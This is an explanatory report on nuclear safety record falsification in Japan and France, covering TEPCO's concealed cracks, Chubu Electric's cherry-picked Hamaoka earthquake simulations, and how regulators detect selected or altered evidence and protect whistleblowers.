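Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reports that the contractor Hitachi found cracks in neutron-measuring equipment at Fukushima in 1992, probably the same case as the instrument housing. TEPCO asked Hitachi to delete any mention of the cracks from its reports, and a senior Hitachi official agreed because TEPCO was a client.

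In 1998, before the GE inspector warned it, the ministry received an anonymous tip about cracks in the shroud of Fukushima Daiichi 2. It sent inspectors to check the records and the old shroud, which TEPCO was replacing. TEPCO had the cracks deleted from the English report to match the Japanese one, and used a metal plate at the base of the shroud's temporary stand to hide them. As a result, the inspection made an accurate tip look false. TEPCO had enough warning to alter the report and hide the cracks, so inspectors following up a tip should secure copies of the records before the company knows why they are visiting.

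### Why staff thought it harmless

TEPCO said in its report to the ministry that maintenance staff cared most about finishing inspections and restarting reactors on schedule. The company said this "fostered the mistaken idea" that they didn't have to report a problem unless it affected safety. Staff were also expected to follow precedent, even if they believed something was wrong.

Tsutomu Toichi of Japan's Institute of Energy Economics blamed the rules as well. He told The Christian Science Monitor for *Cracks in Japan's energy sector* that Japan required a shutdown even for trivial cracks that would not have stopped a reactor in other countries, so power companies decided for themselves what was dangerous. NISA, the nuclear safety agency that the ministry set up in January 2001, later proposed a standard for assessing defects in working reactors. Opponents of nuclear power saw this as rewarding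 an industry that had broken the old rules.

Over-strict rules explain why someone might leave a small crack out of a report, but they don't explain the black paint as well, because a person who paints over a repair expects an inspector to object to it. The staff who judged the cracks harmless were also under pressure to restart the reactor on time, and because they didn't report the cracks, no one else could check their judgement.

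TEPCO maintained that none of the 29 cases raised a safety issue. NISA's preliminary findings, reported in The Japan Times' *agency named tepco informant* (2002), were that six cases might involve a failure to meet technical requirements, five involved neglected or falsified inspection results, and four showed a poor attitude to safety. NISA saw no problem with the other 14, which it attributed to differences of technical opinion between TEPCO and GE. NISA's 15 problem cases are close in number to TEPCO's own 16, so the two mostly disagreed about how serious the cases were.

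The six possible technical failures were cracks in the shrouds of five reactors and in one steam dryer. NISA said the cases had no serious impact on the safety of operating reactors. That is possible, but Nuke Info Tokyo's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, from a Japanese anti-nuclear group's newsletter, points out that NISA relied on TEPCO's calculations. Somebody other than TEPCO should have repeated those calculations after such an admission.

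### Two years of questions

The dates below come mainly from TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*. The Japan Times, citing unnamed sources, reports the letter, the September inspection and the documents the ministry passed on. Modern Power Systems reports the ministry's first contact with GE.

| Date | Step in the inquiry |
|---|---|
| 3 July 2000 | The inspector writes to the ministry and gives his name and address. |
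| 4–5 July 2000 | The ministry telephones TEPCO about a steam dryer inspection in 1989. TEPCO replies that it cannot confirm the problem. |
| September 2000 | The ministry inspects the reactor and does not find the problem. |
| 25 December 2000 | The ministry repeats the request in writing, encloses the informant's documents and asks about a lost Allen wrench. |
| June–July 2001 | NISA suggests that TEPCO ask GE about the dryer. GE replies that the person then in charge has left. |
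| August 2001 | TEPCO answers both questions in writing. |
| November 2001 | The ministry contacts GE itself, according to one source in Japan. |
| 10 May 2002 | GE tells TEPCO that there may be 24 more cases. |
| 10–11 June 2002 | GE gives TEPCO outlines of 26 more cases. |
| 29 August 2002 | NISA and TEPCO announce 29 cases. |

The ministry contacted TEPCO, the accused company, the day after the inspector wrote his letter. This would have given TEPCO time to remove any incriminating papers it still held, though many may already have been gone. Modern Power Systems reports that TEPCO's copies of some inspection records were destroyed a year after the inspections. It adds that, according to some sources, the ministry could not confirm the allegations because the records no longer existed and TEPCO had repaired the equipment.

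A missing record of this kind is weak evidence either way, because a company that throws away all its inspection papers after a year would have lost it whether or not it had done anything wrong. Investigators should next ask who else received a copy. GE was the obvious company to ask because it had inspected the dryer, and it later gave the ministry copies of documents that TEPCO no longer had. An underwater repair should also leave traces outside the maintenance file, such as invoices and the welders' radiation-dose records.

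GE's copies also needed checking, because TEPCO had ordered GE staff to revise the report on the 1989 dryer inspection. At Fukushima Daini 1, TEPCO had asked GE for data sheets that dated repairs of 1993 to 1995. GE indefinitely suspended four of its own employees during the investigation. An investigator who asked only for GE's final reports could have received the altered versions, and should also have asked for drafts, raw data and letters between the two companies.

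The ministry's questions to TEPCO were also too narrow. The informant said that someone had lost a set of Allen wrenches in Fukushima Daiichi 1, so the ministry asked about unit 1. In May 2002, a letter from GE placed the incident at unit 3. People often misremember such details years later, and a search confined to the named reactor can make a truthful informant look unreliable. TEPCO could not confirm the loss and eventually classed it among the 13 cases without inappropriate actions.

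The ministry had formally asked TEPCO about only two cases, the wrench and the dryer, before GE disclosed 26 more. Of those two, only the dryer was among the 16 cases that TEPCO admitted. The other 15 therefore came out because the inquiry reached GE's files, although Modern Power Systems mentions that the informant also told NISA about another unreported result. The two original cases and GE's 26 make 28, one fewer than the published total, and TEPCO's chronology doesn't explain the difference.

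### The informant's name

The documents that the ministry sent TEPCO in December 2000 included the informant's signature, according to anonymous sources cited by The Japan Times. The ministry also sent records of his conversations with officials, which included his name. This broke the government's policy of concealing informants' identities. Nuke Info Tokyo also reports the leak as fact.

To search its files, TEPCO needed only the reactor, the component and the year, not the informant's name. Those details can also identify a person, so blacking out the signature would not have been enough to protect the informant. Suppose that 12 people worked on the dryer in 1989 and three of them knew about the unrecorded welding. Asking about the welding would narrow the possible informants to those three, while asking about the dryer would narrow them only to the 12. A request for every inspection report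 on reactor internals at all 17 reactors could have been prompted by anyone, or by no informant at all.

The ministry had a good pretext for such a request, because it had asked for these inspections. It made a similar request during the inquiry, in 2001, when it told operators to report on their plans for inspecting shrouds. TEPCO's reply that October left out earlier signs of cracks at three reactors. If the ministry had already collected GE's reports on all the shrouds, it could have compared them with the reply and caught the omissions within days. It would then have had its own evidence, and TEPCO would have had no reason to suspect an informant.

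GE posed a similar problem because it employed the informant. A letter to GE about one dryer might have exposed him to his managers, which was a good reason for caution. GE said it learned only late that one of its employees had gone to the regulator. Asking GE's lawyers for all of the company's Japanese inspection reports would have been less risky than asking about one job. Sending the same request to Hitachi and Toshiba, which also inspected TEPCO's reactors, would have reduced the risk further.

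Staying in touch with the source also helps. NISA did this and received another lead. An informant can say which colleagues know about a repair, and can check whether a draft question would identify them as the source.

### The ministry's defence

At its press conference on 29 August 2002, NISA said it had needed time to protect the whistleblower and had not known whether it had the right to investigate. The ministry also denied a cover-up, saying it could not go public before it had looked into the claims (Modern Power Systems, 2002).

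An unconfirmed accusation can damage an innocent company, and publishing it early might have exposed the whistleblower. These are good reasons not to publish early, but they don't explain why the ministry waited 16 months to ask GE. The doubts about legal powers are plausible because the inspections were voluntary, but the ministry needed no special power to write to a contractor, and GE says it cooperated promptly once it knew. The claim about protecting the whistleblower is hard to accept if the ministry had already given TEPCO his name.

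Takeo Hiranuma, the minister responsible, conceded that "from common sense, two years is too long". Greenpeace, in *BNFL MOX business in serious doubt as Japan's biggest nuclear firm confesses*, accused the government of withholding vital safety information while claiming the reactors were safe. The Daily Yomiuri, a Japanese newspaper cited in *TEPCO, Credibility, and the Japanese Crisis*, alleged that the ministry had conspired with TEPCO to bury the report.

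The chronology fits a slow and deferential regulator better than one trying to bury the matter. When GE told TEPCO about the 24 further cases in May 2002, TEPCO also learned that NISA had asked GE for details of them. A regulator attempting a cover-up would probably not have asked. The record before November 2001 is less favourable, because the ministry mostly exchanged letters with the company under suspicion.

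A government committee examined how officials had handled the informant and issued an interim report on 28 October 2002. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Govt Agency Proposes “Defects Standards” and Citizens Against the Plan* described the report as a failure, partly because it did not address responsibility.

Delay in acting on a report creates a safety risk. Officials can have the part inspected without making the allegation public. The 2002 announcement led to plans for inspections at five reactors, and NISA warned at the time that up to eight might be running with cracks. NISA could have looked for those cracks earlier under the routine inspection programme, without mentioning a tip.

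### What came out afterwards

Within a month of the announcement, the affair had spread beyond TEPCO and GE. In September 2002 TEPCO disclosed concealed flaws in the recirculation pumps and pipes of eight reactors, which Hitachi and Toshiba had inspected. Other utilities made similar admissions:

- Chubu Electric had given regulators incomplete reports on two Hamaoka reactors, leaving out eight cracks at one of them.
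- Tohoku Electric had not reported cracks in the pipes of Onagawa 1 that dated from 1988. Investigators also said it had found 12 cracks in the shroud, the longest 14 centimetres.
- Japan Atomic Power had covered up shroud cracks at Tsuruga 1 after GE inspections in 1994, 1996 and 1998.

The informant had described one plant, but the practice turned out to be common in the industry. A regulator that confirms a tip should therefore ask similar companies whether they have done the same thing.

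A more serious falsification, in leak tests of the containment at Fukushima Daiichi 1, emerged at the end of September. The containment is the sealed structure around the reactor vessel that holds in radioactive material after an accident. To test it, staff pressurise it and measure how much gas escapes. At Fukushima Daiichi 1, staff injected compressed air during the test to make up for the leak, so that the containment passed. According to The Japan Times' *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension* (2002), NISA said that about 10 TEPCO and Hitachi employees were involved and that all had admitted manipulating the tests and submitting false reports. The two companies disagreed about who had ordered it.

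This happened during a periodic inspection, not a voluntary one. It also undermines the claim that staff hid only harmless things, because the test directly measures whether an important barrier works. The penalty was a 12-month suspension of the reactor.

TEPCO's chairman, president and nuclear chief resigned, along with two senior advisers. Fukushima and Niigata prefectures withdrew their agreement to the use of MOX fuel. In 2003 all 17 of TEPCO's reactors were temporarily shut at the same time, according to the website Tokyo Progressive.

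Even so, the 2002 reviews missed a great deal. Nuke Info Tokyo complained that the interim reports utilities filed that November covered only voluntary inspections from the previous three years. In December 2006 the ministry ordered TEPCO to review its older data, after the company found that staff had falsified cooling-water data at Fukushima Daiichi in the late 1980s. According to an Associated Press report in Dawn, TEPCO then admitted to nearly 200 falsifications at its three nuclear plants between 1977 and 2002. In 1992, for example, an emergency cooling pump at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa failed during a government inspection, and staff faked its test operation. TEPCO was unlikely to be punished because the three-year limit for prosecution had passed.

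Other utilities made disclosures too. In March 2007 Hokuriku Electric revealed that in June 1999, during a shutdown of its Shika 1 reactor, three control rods had slipped out of position and an unplanned nuclear chain reaction had run for about 15 minutes. Staff had kept the incident out of the records and had not told the regulator. An investigator could have exposed it only with the raw instrument data or the help of someone who had been in the control room.

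Nobody can tell from an order to review decades of records whether an employee has talked, which is an advantage over a targeted question. The weakness of such an order is that the company does the searching.

### The French reporting channel

France set up its channel for insiders after the marked files came to light at Creusot Forge. In 2018 ASN announced measures against fraud, including a system for whistleblowers, two anti-fraud specialists and a requirement that licensees report any fraud they detected. The online portal opened that November. By the following May it had received 22 warnings, according to Insurance Journal (2019), and ASN had referred four cases to the criminal courts. The portal began as a voluntary scheme, but a 2022 decree made ASN an official recipient of whistleblower reports on nuclear safety and radiation protection.

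ASNR, its successor, replaces informants' names with pseudonyms. Only a judicial authority can force it to reveal an identity, and ASNR (2026) says this has never happened. The agency accepts anonymous reports but prefers to have contact details, because it often needs to ask for clarification. A growing number of informants also give in-depth interviews.

The figures for 2023 come from ASN's *Counterfeit, falsification and suspected fraud in the nuclear field* (2024), and the later ones from the regulator's annual reports. "Cases" here means cases of counterfeiting, falsification or suspected fraud.

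| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports through the website | 33 | 46 | About 53 |
| Reports by all routes | About 49 (estimate) | 74 | 89 |
| Reports checked by inspection | Not published | 15 | 12, some still planned |
| Cases identified or examined | 43 | 104 | 120 |
| Inspections that covered fraud | Not published | More than 70 | More than 120 |
| Referrals to prosecutors | Not published | 3 | 1 |

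The often-quoted figure of 33 reports for 2023 appears to include only those submitted through the website, so comparing it with the 74 for 2024 would exaggerate the increase. ASN put the increase at about 50%, which implies roughly 49 reports by all routes in 2023.

ASN carried out 53 inspections at suppliers of the main licensees in 2023. ASNR counts 74 inspections in 2025 at factories that made pressure equipment, other safety-related equipment, fuel or transport packaging. The two totals may not cover the same kinds of visits.

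Most cases seem to come from sources other than insider reports. Licensees find many through their own checks, inspectors find others, and a few come from foreign news. The totals also include suspected cases that the regulator later cleared, so fewer than 120 may have been actual fraud. There were 13 cases in 2021 and 24 in 2022. ASNR attributes much of the growth since then to better detection, which is plausible because it ran an inspection campaign on fraud at every major nuclear installation in 2024 and 2025.

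In 2025, cases in manufacturing rose from 16 to 36, while those in plant operation fell from 76 to 66. Thirty-two of the year's 120 cases concerned suppliers whose conduct might have affected several customers, compared with 15 the year before. Examples include hidden weld repairs and parts bought from brokers outside the normal traceability chain.

Wider publicity probably explains part of the rise in whistleblower reports. EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *New Report on France’s Whistleblowing Protection in 2024-2025* says reports to all of France's designated authorities grew from 2,000 in 2023 to more than 10,000 in 2025. Reports to ASNR grew much more slowly, and ASNR says the most notable increase in 2025 was in reports about industrial uses of radioactivity, often in low-stakes cases such as handling old smoke detectors.

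The regulator uses inspections to gather evidence about what an insider has reported. It can arrive unannounced, and it processes the results like those of any routine inspection. More than 120 inspections in 2025 covered fraud, so a supplier can't easily conclude from a visit that an employee has complained. Inspectors also look for records that the suspect didn't write. If a technician signed for a check inside a plant's controlled area on a certain day, the access log should show that the technician went in. If it doesn't, the inspector can confront the company with the log without mentioning the informant. In 2025 the regulator examined several cases in which someone had signed for work in a controlled area without entering it.

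Instead of inspecting, ASNR may analyse the technical question itself, pass the report to another authority or ask the responsible company for information. The Japanese ministry began by asking the company in 2000, so such requests need the same precautions about wording and timing.

ASNR publishes no details of individual cases, so outsiders cannot check how well it follows up reports. This is a drawback, but in a small workshop a description of the fraud may be enough to identify the person who reported it. *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* reports that Japan's current regulator, the NRA, normally publishes its dealings with power companies but withheld information about its 2025 inquiry into earthquake data for the Hamaoka plant, partly to protect the informant.

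## Detecting evidence selected to give a wanted result

The earthquake data in the Hamaoka inquiry came from a licensing calculation, not from a manufactured part. Chubu Electric, which runs the Hamaoka nuclear plant, had calculated how hard an earthquake could shake it. Staff could improve the result without changing any numbers, by running the calculation many times and submitting the run they preferred. Every entry in such a record can be true, so a reader has to look for signs of selection.

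Hamaoka's reactors have been shut since 2011. Chubu applied to restart unit 4 in February 2014 and unit 3 in June 2015. It had to give the NRA a design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must withstand. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) notes that a lower figure could make earthquake-proofing cheaper and construction shorter. Chubu also expected a restart to save about 260 billion yen a year in electricity purchases, as Chang-Ran Kim of Reuters reports in *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report*.

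### What Chubu told the regulator

Engineers cannot predict exactly how a fault will break, but they can still estimate the shaking at the plant. One method is to divide the fault into a grid, simulate a small earthquake in each cell and add up the waves that reach the plant. Chubu used a version called the statistical Green's function method, in which random numbers set where in each cell the waves start and how the peaks and troughs of the small earthquakes' waves line up. Two valid runs with different random numbers therefore give different shaking for the same earthquake.

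The company therefore needed a rule for picking one motion. Chubu Electric's *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026), its report of 31 March to the authorities, describes the rule it gave the NRA in January 2019. Chubu said that for each case it computed 20 motions with different random numbers and averaged their response spectra, which show how strongly a motion shakes structures that sway at different speeds. It said it then took the motion closest to the average as the "representative wave". Chubu submitted representative waves for 225 cases, each combining an earthquake source, a set of assumptions about it and a point where the fault starts to break.

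A company that follows this rule gets a fairly typical ground motion. Kamisawa, who writes for a Japanese anti-nuclear group, considers the rule too rough for judging a nuclear plant even when it is applied honestly (*Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, 2026). The NRA broadly approved the design basis ground motion in September 2023 (The Japan News, *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data*, 2026).

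### Method 1: generate many sets and keep one

Chubu actually used two procedures, which it calls Method 1 and Method 2. Under Method 1, in use by about 2012, Chubu generated several sets of 20 motions, each set with its own representative, then looked at all the sets and chose one. Each set came from a different combination of seeds, the starting values for the random numbers. Ten seeds for the starting points of the waves and ten for the small earthquakes give 100 combinations. Chubu commonly generated 100 sets, but some cases had only five and one had 300.

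Suppose 10% of honest sets would give a result the company likes. The chance that at least one of *k* sets is favourable is then 1 − 0.9ᵏ, or 88% for 20 sets. This is the sampling formula used for the Creusot Forge archive, except that here the repeated draws help the company instead of an auditor.

| Sets generated | Chance of a favourable set if 10% are favourable | Chance if 1% are favourable |
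|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.99% | 63% |
| 300 | Over 99.99% | 95% |

Whichever set the company submits, all 20 motions in it are true outputs of the model, their average is correct, and the representative is the motion closest to that average. The reader is misled because they see one set and don't know about the other 99.

Generating 100 sets is acceptable if the company reports the average of all 2,000 motions or shows how the sets vary. Reported that way, the 100 sets give a better estimate of typical shaking than one set does.

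### Method 2: choose the motion first

According to Chubu Electric, Method 2 followed a review meeting in May 2018. The NRA told the company to include an earthquake on the A-17 fault, which lies close to the plant, and to assume that earthquakes on nearby faults could start at a shallower depth than 8 kilometres. Chubu settled on 5 kilometres and had to recalculate. For faults like this one, staff described roughly the following steps:

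1. They looked at the representative waves of, say, 100 sets and found none suitable.
2. They put all 2,000 motions into a spreadsheet and kept those that stayed within a design curve that Chubu had already drawn using a simpler method.
3. They plotted the remaining motions and picked one.
4. They replaced other motions in its set until the chosen one was the closest to the average.

Chubu also used Method 2 for earthquakes in which a rupture on the plate boundary spreads to a nearby fault. These produce stronger shaking, so staff skipped the first step and accepted motions up to about 1.1 times the design curve. Before choosing a motion, they checked it with the engineers responsible for the earthquake design of the equipment and buildings. Those engineers are supposed to design the plant for whatever shaking the design basis specifies, but here they had a say in how strong that shaking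 would be.

Kamisawa guesses that the aim was to avoid greatly exceeding the existing design values of 1,200 gal horizontally and 600 gal vertically. (A gal is a unit of acceleration, and gravity is about 980 gal.) The strongest motion that Chubu submitted for the A-17 fault alone reached 1,115 gal horizontally and 535 gal vertically, or 93% and 89% of those values. The spreadsheet step fits this guess because it used a design curve as the limit. But many results obtained honestly also fall below a design curve, so the two percentages are weak evidence by themselves.

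A simplified example shows why Method 1 might not have lowered the result enough. Suppose that single motions vary by 20% (one standard deviation) around the true average. The average of 20 motions then varies by only 20/√20, or about 4.5%, and the lowest of 100 such averages will be about 11% below the true one. Each set's representative lies near the set's average, so Method 1 can lower the result by roughly 11%. But about 130 of the 2,000 single motions in those sets will be at least 30% below average, and with Method 2, staff can pick one of these and put it in a set with other weak motions. In practice, Chubu compared motions over about 90 speeds of sway and in three directions. The motion closest to the set's average overall can still be well below it at a speed that matters to the plant, so Method 1 could have lowered the result by more than the example suggests.

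The actual swaps could be small. In two A-17 cases, staff replaced one and two of the 20 motions.

Under the definitions used so far, a set chosen by Method 1 is a curated record, but Chubu's account of how it chose the set is a falsified one, because some of its staff knew the account was untrue. The company seems to have started by curating and later falsified. In August 2018, staff in the civil engineering department that did this work complained that the review documents did not explain how Chubu selected representative waves. Five months later, Chubu gave the NRA the explanation about 20 motions.

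### What each check would have found

A reviewer could have recalculated every average in Chubu's submission without finding a mistake. The tests for copied or invented numbers would not have helped either, because a computer had produced each motion separately. The NRA needed information from outside the submission to detect the selection.

| Check | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the average and the closest motion from the 20 submitted | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
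| Rerun the model with the seeds of the submitted set | Reproduces the same 20 motions and finds nothing | Produces a motion that the company had replaced |
| Rerun the model with new seeds | May show that the submitted set is unusually weak | May show the same |
| Read the contractor's log of every run | Shows the unused sets | Shows the unused sets and the swaps |
| Fix the rule and seeds before the first run | Removes the choice of set | Makes a swap a visible breach of the rule |

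The contractor's records were the easiest of these to get. The contractor did the computing for Chubu, and in many cases it recorded in its reports that it had made 100 sets and Chubu had selected one. The reports were not a full log, because they left out the results for the unused sets, but they were enough to contradict what Chubu had told the NRA. Chubu has since found evidence of Method 1 or 2 in the contractor's reports for 108 of the 225 cases. If the NRA had asked for the reports on five randomly chosen cases, it would have had a 96% chance of receiving at least one of the 108.

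Kamisawa argues that the NRA should at least have checked the supporting data. The review documents for unit 4 run to about 44,000 pages and the technical evidence behind them to about 78,000, which is too much to expect the regulator to read for every reactor. But it could have checked five reports, and the ground motion was an obvious place to sample because so much of the plant's design depends on it.

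Seeds are useful to a reviewer even without a rerun. The contractor labelled its sets with codes such as S09-R008, meaning the ninth seed of one kind and the eighth of the other. A reviewer who saw that label on a submission could have asked what happened to the sets from earlier seeds, such as S01-R001.

Rerunning the model with new seeds works best on many cases at once. Suppose a reviewer picks 20 unrelated cases, runs 50 new sets for each, and ranks the submitted set against them by strength. If Chubu had not selected sets for their results, about four of the 20 submitted sets would fall in the weakest fifth, and the chance of 12 or more falling there would be about 1 in 10,000. The reviewer has to define "strength" beforehand, because a motion can be weak for a building and strong for a pipe. The cases also have to be unrelated. In 31 of Chubu's 225 cases, the representative used the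 same random numbers as the representative of a related case, so a weak choice in one would show up again in the other.

Chubu had a reasonable argument for using the same random numbers in both cases. If the cases differ only in one assumption about the fault, this isolates the effect of that assumption. But if staff picked the first case because it was favourable, the second also benefits from that choice.

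A rule fixed in advance has to cover every choice that could affect the result. Chubu's calculations varied in small ways that may have been innocent, such as using 21 motions per set in three cases, or comparing spectra at 110 points in some cases and 90 in others. Each option gives the company another chance at a favourable result. If the company chooses the seeds itself, even in advance, it can first run 100 sets privately and then declare the seeds of the best one. The regulator could prevent this by supplying the seeds after the company has submitted its final model.

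Even then, the company could choose favourable assumptions about the fault itself, but reviewers can see those assumptions and argue about them, as the NRA did over the depth of the A-17 fault.

### Why Chubu's own checks failed

Several of Chubu's internal controls could have caught the selection. In June 2018, after the NRA complained that evidence was missing from the review documents, Chubu appointed in-house experts from outside the ground-motion team to check those documents. But for a long time the company did not write the experts' role into its rules, and a manager could approve a document without confirming that anyone had dealt with their comments. The department's quality staff did not object when the team worked without a detailed plan.

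Chubu's quality system also had stricter controls for design work. The design depended on the ground motion figure, but the company did not apply these controls to it, on the grounds that it was a condition for the design and not part of it.

Chubu had no written rule for selecting representative waves and no detailed specification for the contractor, which received its instructions in meetings and emails. A few people in the department reviewed the selections without recording their reasons. Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reports that NRA inspectors also found almost no records of how Chubu had set the ground motion. When a result depends on choosing among runs, an auditor should treat missing records of that choice as a serious finding, because the company cannot show that it chose fairly.

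### How the selection came to light

From 2018, staff in the department repeatedly objected that the review documents did not describe what the team was doing, but Chubu did not change them. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) adds that senior management dismissed concerns whistleblowers raised in 2019 and 2021. An informant went to the NRA in February 2025.

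The NRA first contacted Chubu about the ground motion on 15 May 2025. After a meeting six days later, staff assured the company's president that they could answer the questions on technical grounds. Two more meetings followed, in July and September. At the fourth, on 30 October, the NRA asked for the contracts and the contractor's reports, and to see the originals. Less than four weeks later, the department told Chubu's compliance division that the reports showed Method 1 and that it could not give the NRA a reasonable explanation. The department reported Method 2 on 1 December. Chubu informed the NRA on 18 December and made the matter public on 5 January 2026.

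Requesting the original documents achieved more within a month than five months of explanations had. NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka called the selection "a fabrication of screening data", according to Jiji Press' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026), and the NRA suspended its review.

Chubu's report of 31 March sorts the 225 cases as follows.

| What Chubu found | Cases |
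|---|---|
| Evidence of Method 1 | 105 |
| Evidence of Method 2 | 3 |
| Contractor's reports unclear | 77 |
| Representative matched to that of a related case | 31 |
| One set only, with the random numbers of a related case | 9 |
| Total | 225 |

In interviews, staff said they had used Method 2 in 80 cases. The three documented cases and the 77 unclear ones also add up to 80, so they may be the same cases, although the company does not draw that conclusion.

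On 1 July the NRA's secretariat announced that Chubu had kept altering evidence during the inquiry. After the talks began in May 2025, the company had retroactively collected and rewritten data for 69 of the 225 cases. "We suspect there was a cover-up," Yamanaka said (Jiji Press). Chubu's chronology of those months, in the March report, lists the meetings with the NRA but does not mention the rewriting. The secretariat also found that the company had asked its contractor to select favourable data from more than 1,000 motions, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

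In September, a panel of outside lawyers appointed by Chubu reported improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Chubu's March figures would include only 185 improper cases even if all 77 unclear cases were improper. At least 23 of the panel's cases must therefore come from the 40 that Chubu had listed as matched to a related case. The panel may have judged these improper because they inherited an earlier selection, or because Chubu had not told the NRA about the matching.

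None of these counts measures how much Chubu understated the shaking. In March the company said it had not yet established what a proper calculation would give. Some cases may be little affected, but nobody can know which until someone recalculates them.

The panel found that the company's leaders had made an early restart a key target and had harshly reprimanded the team over the slow review, which may have pushed staff towards wrongdoing (ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026)). It did not directly link the leaders to the manipulation. On 14 September, president Kingo Hayashi and chairman Satoru Katsuno announced that they would resign, and Chubu said it would withdraw both applications. Hayashi said the company would apply again after reforms.

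In October Chubu announced a special loss of 380 billion yen (*Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026)), about a year and a half of the savings it had expected from a restart. On 6 November the industry ministry ordered the company to improve its operations, and on 26 November Chubu submitted a plan with 36 measures under 12 headings. An outside committee will check whether Chubu carries them out (日本時事新聞's *中部電力、業務改善計画を経産相に提出 浜岡の地震動不正で元役員7人に報酬返納を要請* (2026)). Chubu also announced action against seven former executives. It asked Katsuno to return half of six months' pay, and a former head of the civil engineering department will return half of two years' salary (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026)).

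The most useful reform for a reviewer of the next application would be to require the applicant to keep the results of every run and give the NRA the complete list. Training and a better company culture may reduce the temptation to select runs, but an outsider can't verify either from a submission.

### Comparing versions at Tsuruga

A reader who keeps earlier versions of a document can also see what its author has changed. In early 2020 the NRA caught altered borehole descriptions this way at Tsuruga 2, a reactor that Japan Atomic Power wanted to restart. The company had drilled into the ground around the plant and submitted logs describing the rock at each depth. When reviewers compared a new version of the logs with an earlier one, they found that the company had changed descriptions without saying so. It had changed the description of some material from unconsolidated, or loose, to consolidated.

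The wording mattered because loose material in a fractured zone can indicate that a fault moved fairly recently, and Japanese rules do not allow important reactor buildings on top of an active fault. Japan Atomic Power said it had replaced descriptions made by eye with results from a microscope. The microscope results may well be more accurate, but both observations were evidence, and by overwriting one the company hid that they disagreed.

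In August 2021 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) decided that it could not judge Japan Atomic Power Company's conclusions without reliable documents. It set two requirements for how the company prepared them, which appear in the NRA's paper on the resulting inspection, *日本原子力発電株式会社敦賀発電所2号機ボーリング柱状図データ書換えに係る原子力規制検査の結果及び今後の対応* (2022). A reader had to be able to trace the survey data, and if the company presented results from several survey methods, it had to explain the basis for its judgement. Both requirements would also suit Hamaoka, where Chubu had not recorded why it preferred one set of ground motions to another.

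In April 2023 the commissioners were again discussing how to proceed after errors in Japan Atomic Power's submission (Nuclear Regulation Authority's *令和５年度原子力規制委員会第１回会議議事録* (2023)). The company filed an amended application on 31 August, and eight review meetings followed. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's annual report, *令和６年度年次報告*, the amendment dealt with whether the K fault, near the reactor, was active and whether it continued into the fractured zones under the reactor building. In November 2024 the NRA rejected the application because the company had not ruled out an active fault under the reactor. It was the NRA's first refusal under the rules it adopted after the Fukushima accident. The altered logs had delayed the review and damaged trust in the company's evidence, but they did not decide the result.

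A reviewer comparing versions can list every change and record whether the author announced it, what new observation supports it, and whether it helps the author's case. Counting the changes that help allows a rough test. If corrections were equally likely to help or hurt, the chance that at least 18 out of 20 would help is about 2 in 10,000. Real corrections may be less balanced, since a better microscope, for example, could legitimately shift many descriptions in the same direction. A reviewer who finds a lopsided count should therefore ask for the original observations before making an accusation.

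Comparing versions can expose later rewriting, such as the changes to the 69 cases, if the investigator has a copy from before the inquiry began. It would not have exposed Chubu's original selection, because the unused sets never appeared in any version. A regulator that suspects selection should therefore get the contractor's files before it questions the company.

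## Deciding whether a part can stay in service when its record is false

By the time an investigator proves that a record is false, the part is often inside a working reactor, as many of the Creusot Forge parts were. A false record doesn't show that the part is bad, because the forge had concealed trivial departures as well as serious ones. The operator and the regulator then have to judge the part on other evidence, usually in four steps:

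1. Recover the true values from the manufacturing file, a laboratory's own records or new measurements.
2. Compare them with the law and the published code, and also with the manufacturer's stricter internal rules.
3. If the papers don't settle the question, test the part. If the test would destroy it, make a copy in the same way and test that.
4. Accept the part, restrict how the plant may use it, or replace it.

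If nobody can recover the true value, the operator has to start at step 3 or replace the part. South Korea treated unverifiable certificates in roughly this way.

Internal rules matter in step 2 even when a part meets the code. A manufacturer normally has a reason for setting a tighter limit than the code's, and an engineer can use that reason to identify which property to check.

### Why the US regulator accepted six deviations

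The NRC, the US regulator, accepted the six American deviations at step 2 because they broke only the forge's own rules, not the ASME code. Without making any measurements, Kendzia and Ortega-Luciano read Areva's explanation of each deviation, checked whether it had a technical basis, and compared the part with the code.

The replacement vessel head for Arkansas Nuclear One 2 contained too little aluminium and nickel. Steelmakers add aluminium partly to keep the steel's grains small, since coarse grains make it more brittle. Nickel improves toughness. Areva replied that the grain size and the final mechanical test results were within specification. This is a good answer because it addresses the properties the two metals are meant to provide.

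Areva had tested the steel in the two Millstone 2 pressuriser shells after the forbidden third austenitisation, and the results were acceptable. Results from before that heat treatment would have been useless, because it could have changed the steel.

The forge had gauged the three VC Summer 1 shells at the wrong temperature, which can leave stresses in the metal or affect its structure. Areva's explanation relied on the later stress-relief treatment and acceptable final tests.

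All three explanations assume that the test pieces shared the part's deviation. A shortage of aluminium affects the whole melt, so any piece of that steel will share it, but a wrong forging temperature may affect one area more than another. Kendzia and Ortega-Luciano don't say where on the Summer shells the test pieces came from, which makes that acceptance the hardest of the three to check.

The fourth American file concerned replacement steam generators at Beaver Valley 1. Areva judged the discrepancies in this file acceptable too, and none of the six notices came from it.

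### What the 2019 inspection added

Two NRC inspectors returned to the forge for five days in March 2019, with observers from ASN. A task force at the forge had begun reviewing the American parts in autumn 2017. It sorted the deviations into the internal and external classes.

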